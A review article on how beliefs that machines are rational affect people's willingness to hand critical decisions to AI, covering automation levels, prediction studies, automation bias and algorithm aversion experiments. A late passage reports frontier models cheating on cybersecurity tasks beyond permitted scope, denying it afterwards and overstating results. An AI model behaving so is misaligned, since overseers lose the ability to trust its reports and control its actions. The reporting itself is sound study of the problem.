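# How beliefs about machine rationality lead people to hand critical decisions to AI

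## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

People hand a decision to a machine when they give it some or all of the authority to decide, from following its advice to letting it act alone. Hospitals, airlines, courts and welfare offices have done this for decades, first with printed tables, formulas and autopilots and more recently with artificial intelligence (AI). The most worrying cases involve critical decisions, in which a mistake can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. A common explanation for why people hand over such decisions is that they believe machines are more rational than humans, meaning more consistent, less prejudiced and better at reasoning. If that belief also makes people less watchful, it threatens human oversight, which is a responsible person's practical ability to understand, check, overrule and stop a system.

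### From advice to command

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to detain a defendant until trial. A computer program could give the judge an estimate, based on past cases, of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. It could recommend detention and leave the order to the judge. It could issue the order unless the judge blocks it within the hour, or issue it with no judge involved.

Engineers have had terms for these differences since Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were writing about the remote control of underwater vehicles, but the levels soon spread to other fields. The table below applies the scale to the detention case, using the wording that the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) reproduces in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

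| The program's part | What happens in the detention case | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge reads the file and decides | 1 |
| Informs | The program lays out the options, or narrows them to a few | 2–3 |
| Recommends | The program proposes detention; at level 5 it also issues the order once the judge approves | 4–5 |
| Decides unless vetoed | The order takes effect unless the judge stops it in time | 6 |
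| Decides alone | The order takes effect; the judge hears of it afterwards, on request, or never | 7–10 |

If the judge does nothing, the program's proposal to jail the defendant has no effect at level 5, but at level 6 the defendant goes to jail.

A risk estimate is hard to place on this scale, because levels 2 and 3 concern options for action and an estimate is only information. Shneiderman describes a refinement from 2000 that divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A risk score automates the second stage and leaves the choice of action to the judge.

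A judge with a hundred files and one afternoon may approve every recommendation a program makes. The judge still formally decides, but the program then has far more authority than the court's rules give it. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) makes the same point about a bank employee who grants or refuses credit using an AI system's assessment. Such a decision is only partly automated, yet the risks of discrimination largely match those of full automation, because a computer's recommendation can look rational and infallible and people may follow it blindly. Official categories can miss this. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for instance, places automated credit decisions under "human-on-the-loop" as long as humans can override them afterwards, so a lender could meet this condition without ever overriding a decision.

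Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's levels more seriously than expected, and Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks help anyone design or run a highly automated system. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human to computer implies that every gain in automation takes away some human control. A surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision, whereas an airbag acts too fast for anyone to control it. The levels are still a convenient way to describe who may do what, but they are a poor measure of how much control a person has kept.

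### Four meanings of "rational"

People who call a machine rational may mean that it is consistent, accurate, unemotional or unbiased. Consistent means that the same input always yields the same output. Accurate means that the outputs match the facts, or what later happens. Unemotional means that anger, pity and fatigue do not affect the output. Unbiased means that the machine does not systematically treat some people worse than others without good reason. Researchers use the term "perceived objectivity" for the belief that a machine's output is free of feeling, interest and prejudice, whether or not it is. Much of this belief consists of thinking that the machine is unemotional and unbiased.

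A machine can have some of these properties and lack the rest. Imagine two districts whose residents behave alike, but police patrol the first twice as heavily, so the same conduct leads to two arrests there and one in the second. A program that detains every defendant with two or more arrests has no emotions and applies the same rule to everyone, but it will jail a resident of the first district and release an equally risky resident of the second. Its consistency does some harm here, because it repeats the same mistake against the same people, whereas the mistakes of erratic judges would be spread more widely.

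### Where the belief got its warrant

A good deal of evidence supports the belief in machine accuracy, and some of it predates the electronic computer. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the first comparison of the two methods to a study of 3,000 parolees that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each case, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable and how many unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting which parolees would succeed and much worse at predicting which would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the count produced a forecast for every one.

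By 1954 there were about 20 studies of this kind, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In "clinical" prediction an expert combined the facts in their head, while in "statistical" prediction a formula or table combined them. Once later critics had corrected the one result that Meehl had scored for the clinicians, the formula did at least as well as the expert in every study, often with less information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors read each freshman's test scores, personality inventory and eight-page form, then interviewed the student before predicting their grades. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

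Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even crude formulas can work. He studied 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon whose teachers had rated them some time after admission. For each student, he put an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated .48 with the teachers' ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the teachers' ratings, though Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the students.

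Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then tested formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction. In one task, judges predicted students' first-year grades at the University of Illinois. On average, the judges' predictions correlated .33 with actual grades, compared with .51 for the randomly weighted formulas and .60 for a formula that weighted all factors equally.

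In Dawes's explanation, people still have an important part, because experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, though bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' coded observations did.

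This also shows that a formula can be consistent without being accurate. Dawes notes that even the random formulas are perfectly reliable, in the sense that they never vary from one day to the next. If every sign in his admissions formula were reversed, so that good grades counted against an applicant, it would be just as consistent, but its correlation would fall from .48 to −.48. The formula's accuracy depends on people choosing correctly whether each factor counts for or against an applicant.

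The largest tally, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled studies of health and human behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier count from the same project, Grove and Meehl reported that 64 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted results as roughly equal if the gap was smaller than, for example, a 50% hit rate against a 60% one. The eight studies that favoured the clinician had no obvious feature in common, and in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had more information than the formula.

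A court or hospital that prefers a tested formula to an expert's hunch may have good reason, and refusing the formula can also harm people. The idea still has popular appeal. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's finding that how often couples made love minus how often they fought predicted whether they were happy.

But the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the general belief in machine rationality. In nearly half the studies, the formula and the human judges did about equally well. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in those cases because it usually costs less, but cost matters less when a defendant is owed reasons. Even the better method could predict rather badly, since a correlation of .48 accounts for only 23% of the variation in the ratings. And "mechanical" meant a procedure whose results anyone could reproduce exactly, with a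 record that researchers had checked against real outcomes. A chatbot that answers the same question differently on two occasions does not fit that description, and a new risk program deserves the same confidence only after someone has tested it.

These studies compare a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they also leave out a judge who looks at a program's recommendation.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

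Researchers separate trust, which is what a person feels or believes about a machine, from reliance, which is what the person does with its output. The two can differ. In *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka reports five experiments done for the US space agency NASA. In one, 40 students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka's team warned them that the aid could err and that their gauges never did. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students guessed about 82%, so they trusted it less than it deserved. Yet on the six occasions when its instruction contradicted the gauges or the map, they followed it 3.92 times on average. That number may not carry over to professionals, because the participants were students and were busy with a joystick task throughout. The experiment does show that people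 who are sceptical of a machine can still follow its wrong instructions.

Whether reliance is a mistake depends on whether the machine was right:

| | The person follows the machine | The person overrides the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: the judge rejects a sound recommendation |
| **The machine is wrong** | Over-reliance: the judge adopts a bad recommendation, or misses a danger the program failed to flag | Appropriate override |

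In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Over-reliance includes two different errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a judge detains a harmless defendant on a program's recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the judge overlooks a threat to a witness because the program had no field for such threats.

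Automation bias, one way of making these errors, means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The term describes how a person reached a decision, so the table cannot show whether automation bias occurred in any single case. A judge who signs every order unread lands in the top left cell whenever the program is right, which is most of the time if the program is good. Another judge may study the whole file, agree with the program and still be wrong. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a fault of attitude that training would cure, when several different mechanisms can produce the same error.

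Accepting some over-reliance can be reasonable. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a judge working alone is right in 80. A judge who always follows the program would adopt ten wrong recommendations but make half as many mistakes as before. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the program improves on that only if the judge can identify cases in which the program is more likely to be wrong than right. In detention cases, it is hard to tell whether a judge can do this, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

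### The causal claim

The worry about machine rationality is that people who believe machines reason better than humans will come to prefer a machine's judgement and so delegate decisions to it. They will then check its decisions less carefully, and if this goes on for long enough, the loss of oversight will be lasting. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next, and Dawes's anecdotes from the 1970s show some of the ways this can happen.

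People do not always accept a formula with a good record. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though it had beaten the clinicians who attempted the same task. People may also prefer to hand over only part of a decision. Dawes knew of four universities that selected applicants with a linear model, and all four used it as a first screen and left the final choice to human judgement. In other cases, the law may require a person to make the final decision.

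People can also delegate decisions without believing that machines are rational. Dawes once proposed a points system for sharing out cuts to fellowships at Oregon and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system because its members had realised that they could not defend cuts made by intuition, politically or ethically, not because they had come to admire formulas.

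The later links are no more certain. A judge who writes down a provisional decision before seeing the program's recommendation can still check one against the other. A lapse in checking need not last either, since an institution can withdraw a tool, as the Ann Arbor hospital did, if it still has people with the skill and authority to do the work. Many small handovers could perhaps wear away that skill and authority across a whole society. This possibility underlies the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that humans could lose influence to AI without any sudden takeover.

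## What people believe about how machines reason

Questionnaires can measure what people say about how rational machines are, but people do not always act on what they say. Some researchers have therefore used games with real money, in which players' choices give clues to what they expect from an AI system.

### A guessing game against chatbots

In the beauty contest, a game from economics, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average pick wins. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play it in groups of three for a £3 prize, split between any who tied. Each student played against two other students and later against two large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in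 the two settings (a "within-subject" design). The students learned no results until the end.

Perfect reasoners who expected each other to reason perfectly would all pick zero. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67, and it makes no sense to pick a higher number. If everyone sees this, nobody picks a number above 67, so the target cannot exceed 44. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to zero in 11 steps. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If all three pick zero, they share the prize, and anyone who switched to a higher number would lose.

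Zero does not always win, however. If three players pick 0, 20 and 60, the target is about 18, and the player who picked 20 wins. How low a number people pick therefore depends partly on how much reasoning they expect from their opponents.

The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against the language models. Half of them picked lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% picked higher ones, by about 7 points. The number who picked zero rose from 3 to 11. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, so much of the drop came from a few students who reasoned all the way to zero. Zero was more common among students who had reasoned well in other tasks, for instance by seeing that zero can never lose when there are only two players. That difference was not quite statistically significant, and the paper's counts for this group are inconsistent.

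Six of the 11 students who picked zero against the models said the models could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other. Some students therefore expected goodwill from the models as well as logic. Cooperation is an odd reason to pick zero, though, because the three players would split the prize equally if they all picked the same number, whatever it was.

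The experiment is small, and practice may explain some of the result because every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first task. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out that session, the gap between the averages shrank from 6 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The instructions also described the opponents as "advanced language models", which may have raised expectations.

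Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had picked 50. Claude's answer was that a middle number would balance the risks of going too high and too low. ChatGPT's answer cited a "centipede game" strategy, but that is the name of a different game. If all three players picked 50, the target would be 33, so neither answer followed its reasoning through. Some students had picked zero because they expected flawless logic from the models, but neither answer showed it.

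The mistake did not reduce the students' winnings, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who both pick 50. If they had seen only their winnings, they would have had no reason to think less of the chatbots.

### Two boxes and a predictor

People may also believe that an AI system can predict what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a puzzle called Newcomb's problem in four online studies with 1,305 people. A player can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player does not know the prediction and cannot change what is in Box B.

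| | The prediction was "only Box B" | The prediction was "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **The player takes only Box B** | $3 | $0 |
| **The player takes both boxes** | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes pays $1 more. But if the AI system predicts well, people who take only Box B will usually get $3, while people who take both will usually get $1. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right, and Naito and Shirado do not call it irrational to take only Box B. On the second argument, if the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking only Box B pays 3*p* dollars on average and taking both pays 4 − 3*p*, so Box B alone is better only when *p* is above two-thirds.

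The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI system was, and no AI system actually predicted anything. In the first study, 41% of people who believed an AI system had made a prediction took only Box B, compared with 26% of people who believed a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 45% for an AI system and 15% for a random generator. Some participants first chatted briefly with a language model about their attitudes to luck and risk, but this made no clear difference.

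Across the two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. Odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who kept it, so the share who gave it up rose by less, about 1.6-fold in the first study and nearly threefold in the second. Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That figure is probably too high, because many people took only Box B even when a random device had filled it.

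Some participants' written explanations also fit poorly with deference. One person expected the AI system to predict a cautious choice and took only Box B to defy that prediction. But if the system had made that prediction, Box B would have been empty.

In the second study, players who took one box and players who took both also gave similar estimates of the system's accuracy. On average, people in the AI conditions guessed that it would predict their choice about 62% of the time, which is better than chance but below the two-thirds that would justify giving up the dollar. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups reasoned differently, with some people treating their own choice as a sign of what the system had already predicted and others treating the two as unrelated. This means that two people deciding whether to delegate to a machine can have the same opinion of it and respond differently.

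Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the effect. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, which covered their awareness, use and evaluation of AI, were more likely to take only Box B. So were people who liked taking risks, while general attitudes towards AI made no detectable difference. These analyses were exploratory, so the link with AI literacy needs a separate test, but they provide no evidence that knowing more about AI protects people from deferring to it.

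The third study used everyday stories. In one, a job applicant has finished interviewing at a company that makes offers only to people it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has already decided, and the applicant must choose whether to accept another company's interview. Across three such stories, people made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 11% of cases when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI system had made one and 37% when a human expert had. Some participants objected to AI making such predictions at all, which may have weakened its influence. The result counts against the view that people are especially swayed by machines, because predictions from human experts had a somewhat larger effect.

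In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For half of them, the prediction was always "both boxes", so anyone who took only Box B got nothing and saw that the prediction was wrong. Fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, but 31% still did in the final round, about twice the share who did so with the random generator in the second study. Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that the effect persists after repeated failures. However, the group figure doesn't measure how many failures each person had seen, because anyone who took both boxes in an earlier round saw a correct prediction.

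The predictions also seemed to improve, with 51% turning out correct in the first half of the study and 59% in the second. But the system had repeated the same prediction in every round, and the players had changed their behaviour to match it. Anyone who looked only at the success rate could have concluded that the AI system was learning.

### Why people expect so much from machines

People had high expectations of machines long before chatbots. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students prepared to look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 photographs, each shown for about three-quarters of a second. Half expected help from a computer program and half from an earlier participant. Although the researchers warned both groups that their helper was not perfect, the students predicted that the program would make only 14 errors,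 compared with 46 for the person. They had not seen either helper at work, so they must have relied on general ideas about machines and people.

Researchers call the expectation that machines will perform almost perfectly the "perfect automation schema". Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has produced contradictory evidence, so the expectation may not be universal. It differs from automation bias because a person can expect a lot from a machine before ever using it.

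High expectations did not always make students rely on the program. In related experiments, Dzindolet's team had students judge the photographs and then choose whether their own answers or the program's would determine a reward in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had learned that the program did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people compare a machine with themselves and tend to overestimate their own ability. Someone may therefore think a program is excellent without thinking it is better than they are.

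The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar offers a more general explanation, which he calls the machine heuristic. This is a mental shortcut in which people assume that something is accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it. A reader who learns that software selected the day's news may assume, without looking at the stories, that nobody's politics affected the selection. On this account, people take the shortcut when something reminds them that they are dealing with a machine, and are less likely to take it when the machine looks human-like. A bare risk score might therefore seem more objective than the same judgement from a friendly chatbot.

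People can hold the shortcut along with some unflattering views of machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three surveys of 1,129 people in total, which produced a seven-question scale for measuring how strongly someone holds the belief. The descriptions of machines associated with the belief fell into six groups, which included expert, efficient and fair, but also rigid and superfluous. A person could, for example, believe both that a sentencing program treats everyone alike and that it would miss what is unusual about a particular defendant.

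Another part of the explanation is that people regard thinking and feeling as separate abilities. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one question, such as which of two characters was better able to feel pain. The answers about mental abilities fell into two clusters, which the researchers called experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pleasure and rage, while agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought.

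People can therefore rate something high on one and low on the other, as they did when they gave God a high score for agency and a low one for experience. Theriault and Young (2014) cite this work when they explain that people may see a robot as capable of forming complex goals but less capable of feeling pain or fear. Such a machine resembles a common ideal of a judge, who thinks clearly without interference from anger or fear. But the survey did not test whether respondents thought a mind without feelings would make better decisions. The agency cluster also included morality and the ability to recognise emotions, and someone who values those abilities in a judge may not want one that cannot feel.

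People may also trust AI because they have a low opinion of other people. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance in each of 30 situations. Students chose adults most often (35%), followed by AI (28%), and were most likely to choose AI for factual questions such as when someone invented the light bulb. In the three situations that the researchers analysed most closely, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

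This is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The statistical models predicted who would choose AI in those three situations only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 where 0.5 is guessing. The design also biases the result, because a student who distrusts all three kinds of people can only choose between the two machines, and may not trust AI much either. The idea is still plausible for critical decisions. A defendant who expects a judge to be prejudiced has a reason to prefer a program, even if they doubt that it is very accurate.

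### How far the belief holds in December 2026

Some of what the students believed about chatbots in 2024 has since become true. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language and graded by people. Other systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone who now expects a leading model to work out why zero is the equilibrium of the beauty contest is probably right.

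A model that reasons well will not necessarily follow the rules of a task or be honest about breaking them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating when a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each, and adds that most models would not admit to wrongdoing when asked afterwards. The true rates may be higher, because the institute used an AI monitor that could miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's finding that a model's training techniques substantially affect how much it cheats, so ability is not the only cause.

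Models have also done poorly at some tasks that call for judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes AI agents that struggled when they could not improve step by step against a clear measure of success. They made critical errors, found excuses for doing easier versions of the task and overstated what they had achieved. Good scores could also be misleading, because agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Newer models may do better.

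A model can be excellent at mathematics and unreliable elsewhere partly because a checker makes most of its mathematical errors harmless. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 100. If a computer checks each attempt, 500 independent attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the failures use only time and electricity. A doctor who asks a model whether to operate has no such checker, so asking 500 times would produce many answers and no way to pick out the right one. People can accept a verified proof without trusting the model. The proof shows what the model and the checker can do together, but much less about how good the model's unchecked answers are.

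Checkable problems are also easier to train on, because developers can automatically reward a model for every answer that passes the check. For a treatment plan or a research proposal, the reward often has to depend on someone's opinion of the answer, and a model may learn to produce answers that person likes without making better decisions. Some critical decisions involve questions that no checker could settle. A court can measure how often defendants with a given record commit new offences, but it has to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who may be innocent.

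Mathematical skill is still some evidence of wider ability. A model that can follow a proof through hundreds of steps may well detect a contradiction in a medical record that a tired doctor would miss. But a hospital can find out whether it does so reliably only by testing it on medical records. Neither success in mathematics nor the impression that the model reasons like a machine can replace that test.

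## When people prefer an algorithm's judgement and when they refuse it

High expectations of machines affect critical decisions only if they change whose judgement people follow. Some experiments have found algorithm appreciation, where people prefer advice or give it more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Others have found algorithm aversion, where people prefer human judgement even when the algorithm performs at least as well. Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in the tasks researchers gave people.

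### How far advice moves people

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers calculate the "weight of advice", which is how much of the distance to the advice the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, is advised that it holds 160 and settles on 130, the weight they gave the advice is (130 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

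Averaging one's own estimate with that of a randomly chosen person is generally the most accurate policy, and it gives the other person's advice a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore note in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people usually move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3 may distrust algorithms, or may just prefer their own opinion to anyone else's. To tell which, an experiment needs another group that receives the same advice from a human source.

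In the first of several such comparisons by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound too low. Some read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

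People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). The team asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a society for the study of decision making, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

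A further experiment with 671 people found that they favoured the algorithm's advice over human advice but still made too little use of it. The human advice came from one randomly chosen participant, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314. To be accurate, they should have given the human advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of about 1. The actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34.

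Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same advice on four forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave the advice more weight when it was said to come from an algorithm, but the professionals gave it little weight whatever its source. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public. Ignoring the advice was not always a mistake, since it put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at only 12%, and sanctions were imposed in December 2016. The professionals seem to have been reluctant to take advice in general, rather than distrustful of algorithms in particular.

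The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants or volunteer forecasters. This let the researchers keep the quality of the advice equal, but it means the results cannot show whether people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor or a judge.

### What happens after people see mistakes

The best-known evidence for aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real former students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some people first saw the model make 15 practice forecasts, some made their own, some saw both, and a control group had no practice. The first three groups learned the correct answer after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for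 ten more students.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found this in all four studies in which they varied what people saw, even though the model was always more accurate. In the admissions task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In another task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

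Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, but even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. This difference was not statistically significant in one study of about 400 people, but it was significant when the team repeated the study with over 1,000.

People also reacted differently to the model's mistakes than to their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts fail did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

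Unrealistic expectations may partly explain why people are less likely to choose a model after seeing it perform. Before seeing any forecasts, people in the larger airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was six. This fits the idea that people expect near-perfection from machines, but it cannot be the whole explanation. People also greatly overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 exact answers when the true figure was about two. And even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

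Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts at all. One group chose between the model and another participant, and the other group chose between the model and themselves. Together with the earlier studies, this fills in four situations:

| | The algorithm or another person | The algorithm or oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Before seeing the algorithm's mistakes** | 88% chose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | 66% chose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) |
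| **After seeing them** | People were less likely to choose it (Dietvorst and colleagues) | People were less likely to choose it (Dietvorst and colleagues) |

The two famous results therefore differ in that one is about how people regard an algorithm they have not yet seen at work, usually compared with a stranger, and the other is about what they do after it has disappointed them. The 66% figure may also be somewhat high, because people in the same position in the original airline studies had no clear preference.

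An institution may thus be most willing to rely on a program when it knows least about the program's record. Whether it keeps relying on the program depends on which mistakes it sees. If a program recommends releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but a needless detention stays hidden. If court staff reacted as the participants did, they would lose confidence in the program after the first kind of mistake but not the second, regardless of which is more common.

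### The effect of a little control

People are more willing to use an algorithm they know to be flawed if they can change its answers. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. They knew a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose them over their own. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

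The amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts made little difference to how many chose to use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. People with a limit of 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average. In both studies, the option to make changes improved people's results because it led more of them to use the model.

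A change of 2 percentiles can barely correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. The participants accepted the model when given very little control over it, and in this task they were right to. But a benefits officer might likewise accept a bad program because it has an override button, even without the time or information to use it well. An institution can get staff to adopt a tool by offering them only a little control, but human oversight requires enough control to prevent serious errors.

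### Objective tasks and unusual patients

Whether people prefer an algorithm's advice also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants. One compared how often people clicked on advertisements for advice from a human and from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were similar, at 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm, but for dating advice they were 2.1% and 0.5%.

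Castelo and colleagues explain that people credit machines with logic but not with intuition or emotion. People therefore trust algorithms more with tasks that seem objective, or based on measurable facts, than with tasks that seem to depend on opinion or feeling. Gray and colleagues found a similar distinction between thinking and feeling in people's ideas about minds.

Logg's participants, however, gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Logg's team asked for a score from 1 to 100 and offered the estimates of 48 strangers as the alternative to the algorithm. The advertisements instead offered a human adviser to people who might have wanted help with their own love lives.

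The way a task is described can also make it seem more or less objective. When Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index, reliance on an algorithm was 0.41 if the instructions attributed share prices to numerical indicators and 0.22 if they attributed them to feelings and intuition. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 versus 0.36) among people who had read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice that drew more clicks when it presented dating as something to approach with quantitative data.

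These descriptions did not make the algorithm better. When a court presents the decision to jail someone as a factual question about reoffending, judges may be more comfortable with a program's answer. But Castelo's team found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms when the consequences were serious.

In medicine, people worry that a machine will overlook what is special about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this concern "uniqueness neglect". Participants were less likely to use health care from an AI provider than from a comparable human one, and would pay less for it. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision.

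The second exception matters for delegation because the people who hand over critical decisions are often deciding about others. A patient may want a doctor who notices how they differ from other patients, but a hospital manager choosing software for thousands of patients may not share that concern. The third exception means that patients may accept an AI system as long as a doctor formally decides, even if the doctor almost always follows the system's recommendation.

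Resistance was also weaker than some of the team's own wording suggested. In three of the studies, people chose between a human and an AI provider on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 whenever the AI had the better record. People still preferred a better AI to a worse human, though less strongly than they favoured a better human.

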